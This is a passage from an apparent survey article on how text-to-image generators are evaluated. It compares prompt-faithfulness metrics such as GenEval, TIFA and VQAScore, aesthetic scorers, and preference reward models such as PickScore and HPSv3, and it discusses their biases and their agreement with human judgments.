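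To compare the metrics, Kamath and colleagues had people judge whether each item was correct in images from eight generators, and counted an image as correct only if all its items were correct. They measured each metric by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VQA model, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%.

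This is a reasonable but narrow reply to the case against decomposition. The templates guarantee good questions only because they also generated the prompts, and none of those prompts resembles the one about the happy caller. The lead over VQAScore also varies with the prompts and the model answering the questions. It was 94.2% to 93.5% for images from the original short prompts and 94.4% to 90.5% for images from longer, rewritten prompts. When GPT-4o answered the questions, VQAScore led by 91.2% to 90.6%.

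Soft-TIFA may stay accurate for longer, however. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with three VQA models, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Both scores became less accurate on images from generators newer than the VQA model they used, but Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less. The researchers suggest that a question about one item is easier to answer when the image's style is unfamiliar, though they didn't test that explanation.

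The geometric mean doesn't account for how errors accumulate over a long prompt. If each of ten items comes out right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 35% of prompts will be entirely right, but the geometric mean of the ten probabilities is still 0.9. The metric can therefore rank images well while overstating how many prompts succeed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean averaged 44.6%, but people judged only 31.0% of the images entirely right. The arithmetic mean was much closer to people's judgments of individual items. It averaged 82.8%, and people marked 84.4% of items correct.

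Real prompts can be harder than the independence calculation implies. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 84.4% of items right, so if items were independent, it would get every item right in about 60% of three-item prompts and 18% of ten-item prompts. The actual figures were 58% and 4%. Either each item is harder to draw when a prompt has more of them, or long prompts contain more of the difficult kinds of item.

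### How GenEval drifted away from people

Kamath and colleagues wrote a new benchmark because the scoring method of the old one, GenEval, no longer agreed with people. GenEval has 553 short prompts and uses an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it recognises and names it. For "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", the scoring works roughly as follows:

1. The detector looks for a bus and a microwave. If either is missing, the image fails.
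2. The program blanks out the background inside each box, and CLIP picks the closest of ten colour names for what remains.
3. The image passes if the bus is green and the microwave is purple.

For a counting prompt, the program counts the detector's boxes, and for a position prompt it compares their coordinates. This avoids some weaknesses of question-based metrics, such as a bias towards answering "yes". In 2023, GenEval's results matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

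The method always made some mistakes. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the boxes overlap too much, and background showing through the holes in an object can spoil the colour check. A larger problem developed as generators got better at drawing odd requests, because they more often produced pictures unlike the detector's training data. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where a toothbrush is usually in a bathroom or someone's hand. When the generator Bagel drew a toothbrush above a bus, as its prompt required, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

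To measure the drift, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements on images from eight generators. The annotators judged an image's match to the prompt separately from its quality. One example in their instructions showed two dogs, one with two faces, which passes on match but fails on quality. Another showed a well-drawn backpack on the wrong side of a sandwich, which fails on match but passes on quality.

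| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the oldest models, the GenEval score and the human score are within about three points of each other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, they are almost 18 points apart, and the model ranks behind both Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval but first with people. New papers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, which is well within an error of that size.

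Developers can also write their prompts with the detector in mind. *Lens* (2026) has a language model rewrite each GenEval prompt before its generator sees it. The instructions describe the detector, the colour check and the box comparison, and ask for a prompt that the generator can draw "in a way that GenEval can verify". The rewriter also receives the benchmark's own record of which objects, counts and colours each prompt requires, and has to follow that record if the two disagree. A score obtained this way partly measures how well the developer knows the test. (GenEval's checks also serve as a training reward, so a generator can learn the detector's mistakes as well.)

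### What outside tests found

Most of these results come from the teams that built the metrics. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that each new metric tends to come with its own test set, which may happen to suit it. They also avoided ratings, because people disagree about them, and instead ordered several images for each of 165 prompts by number of errors. For the cups prompt, one sequence might run from a correct image to one with green cups, and then to one with green cups and no book. A good metric should score each image lower than the one before it. They never compared images with different single errors, such as green cups and a missing book, because people could disagree about which is worse.

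The question-based metrics ranked the images only slightly better than CLIPScore did. On a scale where 100 is perfect, CLIPScore got 71.4 and DSG got between 70.4 and 79.6 depending on the VQA model, excluding one that performed very badly. CLIPScore did better on a second measure, which is higher when the scores of neighbouring groups overlap less. It got 90.7, while no version of TIFA or DSG got more than 85.0. One reason may be that a metric with six questions has only seven possible scores, so images with different errors often get the same score.

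This is surprising given CLIPScore's poor results elsewhere, but the images may partly explain it. Saxon and colleagues used older generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, and many of their sequences contain clean, deliberate errors. CLIP is good at detecting missing objects. In the best-of-nine test, picking by CLIPScore raised Stable Diffusion XL's rating on simple prompts from 3.80 to 3.92, but DALL-E 3's only from 4.51 to 4.53. CLIPScore may detect crude errors but miss the subtler ones that better generators make, which would explain both results. If so, its good results in 2024 are weak evidence that it works on current models.

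Ross and colleagues also found that TIFA and DSG scores fall as the number of questions rises. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.97 on COCO captions, but weaker and less consistent on the trickier Winoground captions. Each score is the share of questions answered correctly, so extra questions don't lower it automatically. The generator or the VQA model must make errors at a higher rate when the prompt is longer. Scores from benchmarks with short prompts therefore aren't comparable with scores from benchmarks with long ones.

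They also ran the metrics on real photographs with human-written captions. These should score close to 100%, but TIFA gave them 83.0%, less than the 85.3% it gave to images from the best generator. Photographs usually contain more clutter than generated images, which may lead the VQA model to make more mistakes. Whatever the cause, a generator that scores in the eighties on such a metric may already be near the point where the remaining errors are the metric's own.

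Neither of these studies tested VQAScore. The best outside evidence for it is the comparison by Kamath and colleagues, who measured an AUROC of 92.4% even though they were promoting a rival metric. Soft-TIFA's developers measured its lead themselves, on prompts they designed it for.

Newer benchmarks are designed to make the judge's task easier. To check the dice in a picture, for example, Hu and colleagues' GenOlympiad has a model draw a box around each die, check the boxes one at a time and try again if any are wrong. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. On 117 hard questions, this method agreed with people 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a model that only looked at the image. Like GenEval, the method locates objects before judging them, but it uses a general model that isn't limited to the objects in COCO.

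If the model can't place the boxes reliably, the benchmark excludes that prompt from that generator's score. This happens more often with weaker generators, whose objects are harder to make out, so their scores are based on fewer and perhaps easier prompts.

### How faithful leading models are

Whether faithfulness is a solved problem depends on the length and difficulty of the prompts. As noted earlier, the best models get nearly all of GenEval's short prompts right, but at most 35.8% of the prompts in *GenEval 2*. Qwen-Image reached that figure with rewritten prompts. With the original ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image led it by 31.0% to 26.8%. The breakdown by type of item, for prompts without rewriting, shows where the errors are:

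| Items drawn correctly (%) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 55.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Attributes | 30.4 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Actions, such as "chasing" | 17.8 | 71.1 | 86.7 |
| Counts, from two to seven | 22.3 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Positions | 11.7 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

Current models almost never leave an object out. Kamath and colleagues trace many of the remaining attribute errors to binding. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is weakest on counts and positions, and gets each wrong about three times in ten. A prompt with two counts and a position would therefore fail about two times in three, even if the model got everything else right.

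Spatial accuracy involves more than position. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tested 23 models on ten spatial skills, using a multimodal model to answer questions about each image. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, got 61.7% of the questions right overall, and GPT-Image-1 got 60.5%. Both models scored between 30% and 34% on two of the three skills the benchmark classes as spatial reasoning.

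Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Qwen-Image-Bench* that leading models have largely saturated basic prompt following and that realism and creativity now matter more. They asked 18 models for images from 1,000 prompts and trained a judge on more than 130,000 images that people with art degrees had marked. For each criterion, an image gets 0 for a failure, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. On matching the Chinese versions of the prompts, GPT-Image-2 had the highest average, at 65.9, and the lowest was 47.9. Even the highest average is barely above a pass, so the claim of saturation fits prompts like GenEval's much better than the detailed requests in their own benchmark.

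The hardest prompts separate the newest systems more clearly. GenOlympiad's quantity and precision prompts cover large counts, exact ratios and instrument readings. Nano Banana Pro met every demand in 17.1% of these, GPT-Image-2.5 in 13.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code, in 40.8%. Code has an obvious advantage in counting because a program can place 35 objects with a loop. The gap was smaller on spatial and three-dimensional prompts, with 26.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 18.4% for GPT-Image-2.5 and 11.2% for Nano Banana Pro.

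Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a calculation, such as dice with a given total, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, since the language model could do the arithmetic and give the image model explicit instructions. The score for quantity and precision also rose, from 13.2% to 24.3%. But on spatial prompts, which depend on putting things in the right place, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

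## Visual appeal and what it ignores

All of the scores above compare an image with its prompt, whereas most scores for aesthetic appeal use only the image. This fits the definition of appeal, but it means a beautiful picture of the wrong thing scores as well as a beautiful picture of the right one.

### Appeal, technical quality, realism and style

Appeal is easy to confuse with technical quality, which is the absence of faults such as noise, blur and compression marks. A grainy photograph taken at dawn can be more appealing than a sharp one of two blue cups under a strip light. *UniPercept* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the two separately and counts composition, style, emotion and overall attractiveness as aesthetics. It also treats richness of structure and texture as a separate category, because an attractive image may contain very little detail.

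Generated images have their own faults, such as a hand with six fingers, even when they are perfectly sharp. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts such structural faults under "quality", together with technical faults and aesthetics. It has a separate category for authenticity, which includes whether an image could pass for a real photograph and is roughly what other papers call realism. A watercolour of the cups wouldn't pass for a photograph, but it might still be the most attractive of the images.

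A style such as watercolour or pixel art does not in itself make an image better or worse. If the prompt names a style, using it is part of following the prompt. Otherwise the generator picks one, and the style may affect how much viewers like the image.

Appeal seems to be harder to score than technical quality. Cao and colleagues compared models' scores for images with people's ratings. GPT-4o's scores had an average rank correlation with the ratings of 0.43 on four aesthetics collections and 0.64 on four quality collections. A model they trained for both tasks reached 0.59 and 0.82. An aesthetic scorer can also match people's ratings much less well when the images and raters differ from those it was trained on. Q-Align, an existing scorer they retrained, had a correlation of 0.55 on the aesthetics collection used to train it and 0.14 on a collection of Flickr photographs.

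### How the scores work

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a widely used appeal score, named after the non-profit that released it. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a prediction of how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It takes the embedding from the image half of CLIP, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

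appeal score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_n e_n + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding. Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the scores come close to people's ratings. Schuhmann also tried more complicated models, some with slightly smaller errors, but kept this one because its ranking of web images looked best to him. About 600 million images from LAION's web collection scored 5 or more, and the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on them.

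*VILA* (Ke, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used people's comments on photographs as well as their ratings. An image-text model was first trained on photographs paired with comments from a photography site, such as "very cool patterns and curls". It could then score a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of phrases like "good image" and "bad image", and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings. A second stage of training used the ratings to adjust the embeddings until, for any two photographs, the higher-rated one was closer to "good image" by a set margin. The resulting score compares every image with the same two words, so it doesn't measure how well an image matches its prompt.

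DeQA-Score, from *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025), measures technical quality. A multimodal language model completes the sentence "The quality of this image is" with one of five words, from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5). The score is the average of the five values, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. An image with 0.1 on "fair", 0.6 on "good" and 0.3 on "excellent" would score 4.2. The model learns from the spread of people's ratings and not only from a single word for each image. Otherwise, two photographs with average ratings of 3.38 and 3.49 would be labelled "fair" and "good" despite their nearly equal ratings. Although the model was not trained on generated images, its scores for them had a correlation of about 0.8 with people's ratings.

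### A score without the prompt

None of these calculations includes the user's prompt, so they can't penalise an image for failing to match it. Suppose an image service accidentally sent every user a picture meant for somebody else. Its average appeal score would stay the same, but its faithfulness score would fall sharply. During training, a generator could return the same attractive sunset for every prompt without losing any appeal reward. Only the KL penalty or a second reward would count against it.

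An appeal score can also be a poor guide to which of two images people choose. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested scores on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices between two images for the same prompt. The LAION predictor scored the chosen image higher in 50.9% of pairs, about the same as guessing. CLIP similarity, which uses the prompt, unlike the LAION predictor, did so in 64.3%. The LAION predictor may have done poorly partly because many users chose the image that matched their prompt better, and partly because their taste differed from the taste in its training data.

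That taste belongs to a fairly small group. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the predictor's training data to its sources. About 60% of the images are photographs from AVA, a collection of entries to an English-language photography competition between 2002 and 2012. Most of the others are generated images rated by AI enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated a small set of logos.

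Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 81,444 works of art, mostly by modern Western painters. It scored 208 of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, at 6.5 or more, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. It also gave low scores to most of the Metropolitan Museum's collection. That result is harder to interpret because much of the collection is objects, and a plain photograph of a beautiful vase may be unattractive.

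The AVA ratings came from competition voters who judged each photograph against a theme, and photographs on negative themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor learned from the scores without the themes, so it may give a frightening picture a low score because of its subject, however well the photographer handled it. Averaging the votes also discards disagreement, which was greatest for unconventional photographs.

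### Appeal as a tie-breaker

Despite these faults, an appeal score can be useful without conflicting with faithfulness, because a prompt leaves most visual choices open. The cups prompt doesn't mention the table, the light, the camera angle, the background or what the cups are made of. Thousands of images would satisfy all six of its claims, and some would look much better than others.

Appeal can decide among images that are equally faithful to the prompt. Suppose a generator draws a plain correct image, a more appealing correct image in morning light, and an even prettier image with one cup missing. Ranking by appeal alone would select the third, while ranking by faithfulness alone would leave the first two tied. A developer who first discards every image that gets any part of the prompt wrong, then picks the most appealing of the rest, will get the correct image in morning light.

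This rule only works if at least one image is correct. As noted earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got everything right in about 4% of ten-item prompts. At that rate, nine independent attempts would produce at least one correct image about 31% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a prompt that the generator gets wrong once is likely to go wrong again. When every image has an error, the developer still has to weigh appeal against errors. Long prompts also leave fewer choices open.

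### Why similarity scores mark down detail

A faithfulness score should not fall when extra detail makes a faithful image more attractive. Ba and colleagues had a language model add details of light, texture and setting to 800 short prompts, then used six generators to make images from both versions. Scores built on CLIP and BLIP, a similar image-text model, were lower for the images from the enriched prompts with all six generators, but the LAION predictor's scores were higher.

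Three existing reward models, fine-tuned from CLIP or BLIP on human choices, also gave the richer images lower scores, though some of the drops were tiny. For Stable Diffusion XL, CLIP similarity fell from 0.367 to 0.338, while the score from HPSv2, one of the three reward models, fell only from 0.272 to 0.271. Training on human choices may have removed much, but not all, of the problem.

Ba and colleagues explain the effect with an approximate formula:

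similarity ≈ S / √(T × (S + E))

T is the information in the text, S is the information that the image and text share, and E is the extra information in the image. Extra detail increases E, which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls. The cups prompt shows how far this could go, if each of its six claims counts as one unit of information:

| Image | Shared (S) | Extra (E) | Similarity |
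|---|---|---|---|
| One claim wrong, almost no detail | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| All claims right, little detail | 6 | 3 | 0.82 |
| All claims right, rich detail | 6 | 18 | 0.50 |

The formula ranks a bare image with an error above both correct ones. The formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation, since CLIP computes a cosine between two embeddings, and Ba and colleagues didn't measure the quantities of information. But it fits CLIP's training on captions, since a short caption leaves out most of a detailed picture.

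### The ICT and HP scores

Ba and colleagues replace the single similarity score with two. The ICT score, short for "image-contained-text", measures how much of the prompt's content is in the image. In the terms above, it is S/T, so both correct images would score 1 and the image with an error would score 0.83, regardless of what else the images contained. The HP score, short for "high preference", uses only the image and rates its looks and detail.

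Both models learned from groups of three images for the same short prompt. Two came from Pick-a-Pic, one that a user had chosen and one that the user had rejected. The third was a new image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew from an enriched version of the prompt. For the ICT model, the training target for each of the older images started from

min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold. Above it, a higher similarity earns nothing more. The new image automatically got a target of 1. The HP model learned to score the new image above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

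Multiplying the two scores gives a combined reward. Once images contain everything in the prompt, their ICT scores can't rise, so differences in reward depend only on the HP score, much as in the tie-breaking rule. But multiplication doesn't give faithfulness strict priority. An image with five of six claims right and an HP score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.75, which is higher than the 0.7 for a fully correct image with an HP score of 0.7.

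The combined score picked the better image in 88.8% of test pairs, against 79.0% for PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic choices. But pairs that included one of the new images, which the researchers had assumed to be the best, make up two thirds of that average. The combined score got all of those right, perhaps by learning to recognise the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On the pairs that users had judged, it scored 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%.

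The tuning results are better evidence. Ba and colleagues used their scores as rewards for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a faster version of the model, and had ten annotators compare the results with the original's on 300 prompts. The annotators preferred the model tuned on the combined score in 67.3% of comparisons, the one tuned on HP alone in 70.9%, and the one tuned on ICT alone in 56.2%. The GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.70 with the combined reward and to 0.71 with ICT alone, so there was no sign of lost faithfulness on short prompts. Tuning directly on CLIP similarity ruined the model, and its GenEval score fell to 0.13.

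Extra detail isn't always welcome, even if it looks good. One of the paper's test prompts is for a single green triangle as a "minimalist geometric element". In the examples shown, the model tuned on ICT drew plain shapes when prompted for them. An ornate triangle gets the same HP score whether the prompt said "minimalist" or "ornate".

### Prompts that ask for an unattractive image

Some prompts rule out the attractive choice. A satirist may want an ugly portrait, a game designer a filthy kitchen, and a photographer a blur that suggests speed. Bleak subjects can still make appealing images, as many admirers of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* would agree, but these images often get low appeal scores. If the prompt asks for dim light and faded colours, an image that follows it more closely is likely to score lower on appeal. Appeal can't be used as a tie-breaker in these cases because the prompt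 already determines which image is better.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs from COCO and twelve visual properties from VisionReward, a dataset in which people rated images on lighting, colour, detail and other properties. For each caption, they sampled two to four of the twelve properties, along with VisionReward's descriptions of a bad rating. A language model then wrote a prompt that asked for the qualities in those descriptions. One prompt describes a dim street with a barely visible red double-decker bus, in faded colours that suggest loneliness.

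Ten generators each drew one image from the original caption and one from the unattractive prompt. They were Nano Banana, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Dev, and six fine-tuned versions of these or related models. Qwen3-VL, a large multimodal model, judged which image in each pair followed the unattractive prompt better. Its judgments agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then gave reward models each pair with the unattractive prompt and checked which image scored higher.

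| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 96.5 |
| CLIP | no | 91.3 |
| PickScore | yes | 85.1 |
| HPS (first version) | yes | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2 |
| MPS | yes | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1 |

HPSv3 did worse than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. For the street scene, it gave 14.56 to the attractive image and 11.89 to the bleak one that the prompt described. CLIP and BLIP do well despite their weaknesses elsewhere, perhaps because words like "blurry" and "dark" apply to the whole picture, so the models don't need to bind attributes to particular objects.

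However, the unattractive image was the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs or more, judging by the other statistics that Guo and colleagues report. A scorer that always chose the less attractive image would therefore match CLIP's score. The table is strong evidence that some reward models favour attractive images, but much weaker evidence that CLIP and BLIP understand the prompts.

The generators varied just as widely. The researchers measured how far each one departed from its usual attractive output by scoring both of its images with HPSv3 against the original caption. A large drop means that the second image looked worse, as the prompt required. Nano Banana's score dropped by 9.4 points and Flux Dev's by 3.2. The score of DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, dropped by only 1.1. For about 64% of the prompts, DanceFlux's second image followed the unattractive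 prompt no better than its first, which it had generated without that prompt.

Not every kind of preference tuning had this effect. Flux Krea, whose developers tuned an earlier Flux model to their own taste, dropped by 4.4 points, more than Flux Dev. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium dropped by 5.2 points before Liu and colleagues tuned it on PickScore and by 2.8 points afterward. But its success rate (how often its second image followed the prompt better than its first) wasn't significantly lower after the tuning, so it still responded to the prompts, even though its images stayed prettier than they should have been.

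Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models on about 10,000 real artworks from LAPIS, a collection of rated paintings. The artworks scored well below generated images, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. HPSv3 gave *The Scream* 5.23, more than two standard deviations below the average for Nano Banana's images for the ordinary captions (mean 12.1, standard deviation 3.0).

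The reward models were trained mainly on photographs and generated images, so their low scores for paintings may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause makes little difference, because a generator tuned on these scores will learn to avoid painterly styles. This is a good argument about the effect on generators, but it doesn't show that the reward models would still give paintings low scores if they had been trained on more of them.

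### Attractive by default

One reply to this criticism is that developers are right to make attractive images the default because most users want them. This seems correct for prompts that don't specify a look. Someone who asks for two blue cups and a red book, for example, probably doesn't want them blurred. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, as long as it obeys users who ask for something else.

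But these prompts specify what the user wants, so a default doesn't apply. When HPSv3 scores a bright street above the dim one the prompt describes, it overrides an instruction. The popularity of bright streets doesn't justify that, just as the popularity of red cups wouldn't justify drawing one for someone who asked for a blue cup.

A developer could answer that such requests are rare, and that ignoring a few of them is acceptable if it makes all the other images better. Guo and colleagues object to sacrificing a minority of users. They also argue that it's unnecessary, since Nano Banana drew attractive images for the ordinary captions and had the largest drop in visual appeal of any generator when the prompt asked for a less attractive image. This shows that one model can do both. Google hasn't published enough about how it trained the model to show what resources this took, or whether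 developers of smaller models have them.

The reply is stronger when it isn't clear what the user wants. Someone who types "a gloomy kitchen" may be hoping for an attractive picture of one, with good composition and rich shadows. The prompts in the study are much more explicit, and some ask for images so blurred that nobody could make out the objects. The study shows what happens when a user insists on an unattractive image, but because a language model wrote the prompts, it doesn't show how often users do this. The people who checked the answers also had no use of their own for the images. It would take a study of people with real uses for such pictures to learn whether a satirist or game designer would choose the more faithful image or the prettier one.

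## Overall human preference as a third standard

Judging faithfulness and appeal separately takes work, so researchers often show someone two images for the same prompt and ask which is better. The answer depends on both standards, but nobody records how much each one counted. Public arenas rank generators by these choices. Developers also use them to train preference reward models, such as ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, which they then use to tune generators.

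### From votes to a reward

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each image has a score r, and the chance that a voter prefers image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The formula also works in reverse. If 70 of 100 voters choose A, the best estimate of its lead is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

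Most images never receive a vote, so a preference reward uses a neural network to compute the score from the prompt and the image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained theirs by minimising this loss over all the recorded choices:

−log σ( r(prompt, preferred image) − r(prompt, rejected image) )

If the network scores the preferred image at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.7, it assigns this choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 38% and the loss is 0.97.

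ImageReward's network started as BLIP. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), started as CLIP, and its score is the similarity between a text embedding and an image embedding. HPSv2, from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), computes its score the same way. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a multimodal language model. Its network also estimates how uncertain each score is, to limit the effect of mistaken votes.

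The formula compares only images for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every image for the cups prompt would leave every predicted vote unchanged. The votes therefore don't determine how a score for one prompt compares with a score for another.

### What the voters had to judge

These rewards are all presented as measures of human preference, but the people who supplied the judgments behind them did quite different tasks. Ban and colleagues describe another, UnifiedReward 2.0, whose training data mixes choices between images with ratings of single images.

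| Reward | Who judged | What they judged | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | hired annotators | quality and harmlessness, usually ahead of prompt match | Stable Diffusion |
| PickScore | users of a web app | no stated criterion | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| HPSv2 | 57 contractors | appeal and quality, then prompt match in close cases | four generators in training, nine in testing, and photographs |
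| HPSv3 | screened annotators and Midjourney users | annotators: aesthetics, prompt match and coherence | HPSv2's images, newer generators, Midjourney, attractive photographs |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | varies by dataset | varies by dataset | generated images, edited images and video |

Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, comes closest to overall preference in the strict sense. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and either chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on 583,747 of these choices by 4,375 users. *FestDPO* (2026) lists a later version of the dataset as having 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts.

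These users knew what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, which outsiders have trouble guessing. Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0% when they tried to predict the users' choices, while PickScore scored 70.5%. Random guessing scores 56.8%, rather than 50%, because the scoring rule gives half a point for some ties.

The annotators for ImageReward and HPSv2 had instructions on how to weigh prompt faithfulness against aesthetic appeal. Xu and colleagues asked the ImageReward annotators to rate each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, for "fidelity" and overall, and then to rank all the images for that prompt. Fidelity here means that objects look right and the picture is pleasing, regardless of the prompt, so a Spider-Man with three legs fails. Under the instructions, fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than prompt match, except when an image clearly matches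 the prompt better and is only slightly worse otherwise.

The guidelines for HPSv2 give more weight to looks. Annotators were to rank images "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to prefer a better-looking image with fewer distortions even if the other one matched the prompt better. For a prompt asking for a cat with two horns, for example, a clean picture of a cat with elf ears should beat a blurred, distorted one. Annotators were to read the prompt closely and choose the image that matched it better only when the two were about equally attractive. This reverses the tie-breaking rule in the previous section, which discards unfaithful images and then uses appeal to choose among the rest.

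Ma and colleagues named three criteria for HPSv3 without ranking them. But they hired only annotators who agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They also wanted photographs to represent the best quality available, so they kept only those that an aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of their category. This filtering probably made HPSv3 somewhat more likely to favor the kinds of images that the predictor scores highly.

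### Why one number hides the weights

Suppose voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the score behind their votes is

utility = 2 × faithfulness + appeal

where faithfulness is the share of the prompt's items that the image gets right. The cups prompt has six items, so one mistake costs 2 × 1/6, or 0.33. If the image with the mistake is more appealing by 0.5, it comes out ahead by 0.17 and wins about 54% of the votes. Most voters choose the unfaithful image, although they all care about faithfulness.

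Anyone who sees only the votes can't work backwards to the weights. Very different weights produce the same 54%:

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on appeal | Votes for an image with one mistake and 0.5 more appeal | Votes for an image with one mistake and equal appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 54% | 48% |
| 2 | 1 | 54% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 54% | 30% |

The last column would distinguish the three groups of voters, but only if the dataset contains such pairs. The scores are just as ambiguous. With weights of 2 and 1, a correct image with an appeal of 0 and an image with one mistake and an appeal of 0.33 both score 2.0, so tuning a generator on this reward would not favor the correct one.

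The choice of image pairs can make the weight voters place on faithfulness almost impossible to detect. If two images get the same number of items right, the faithfulness terms cancel and the vote depends only on appeal, so a weight of 2 and a weight of 200 predict the same votes. This happens even if both images are wrong, such as when both show three cups instead of the number requested. A reward trained on such pairs learns almost nothing but appeal, even if every voter cares deeply about faithfulness. These ties are probably common when both images come from the same generator or from two of similar ability.

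Pairs in which one image is better on both standards reveal little about whether faithfulness affected the choice, because appeal alone can explain the result. The HPSv2 test set has many such pairs because it includes images from weak early generators such as GLIDE. Annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time when they compared GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 65% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0.

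The informative pairs set a plain, correct image against a beautiful, incorrect one. HPSv3's quality control may have removed many of them. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. If that figure is the share of annotators who agree, a pair judged by nine people would need a unanimous vote, and a pair that splits people 54 to 46 overall would get one about once in 200 times. Filtering for agreement removes careless votes, but also pairs where people find the trade-off hard.

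### Signs of how much appeal counts

Ma and colleagues provide a rough way to compare the datasets. They checked how often voters chose the image that scored highest on each of two simple measures, the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, and CLIP similarity, which does.

| Source of the votes | LAION predictor (%) | CLIP similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.4 | 57.1 |
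| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| HPSv2 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| HPSv3 | 59.9 | 48.6 |

For HPSv2, the score without the prompt predicts the votes almost as well as a person would, given that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of those pairs. This fits the instruction to put appeal first, though the weak generators in the test set must also have made the votes easier to predict. On Pick-a-Pic, where nobody gave instructions, the predictor did no better than guessing and CLIP did slightly better. The instructions may therefore account for some of the difference between the datasets.

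The table measures the weights imperfectly. CLIP misses many counting and binding errors and gives lower scores to rich detail, so its 48.6% on HPSv3's votes doesn't prove that those voters ignored the prompt. The predictor's 59.9% may be too high, because the photographs were selected using the same kind of score.

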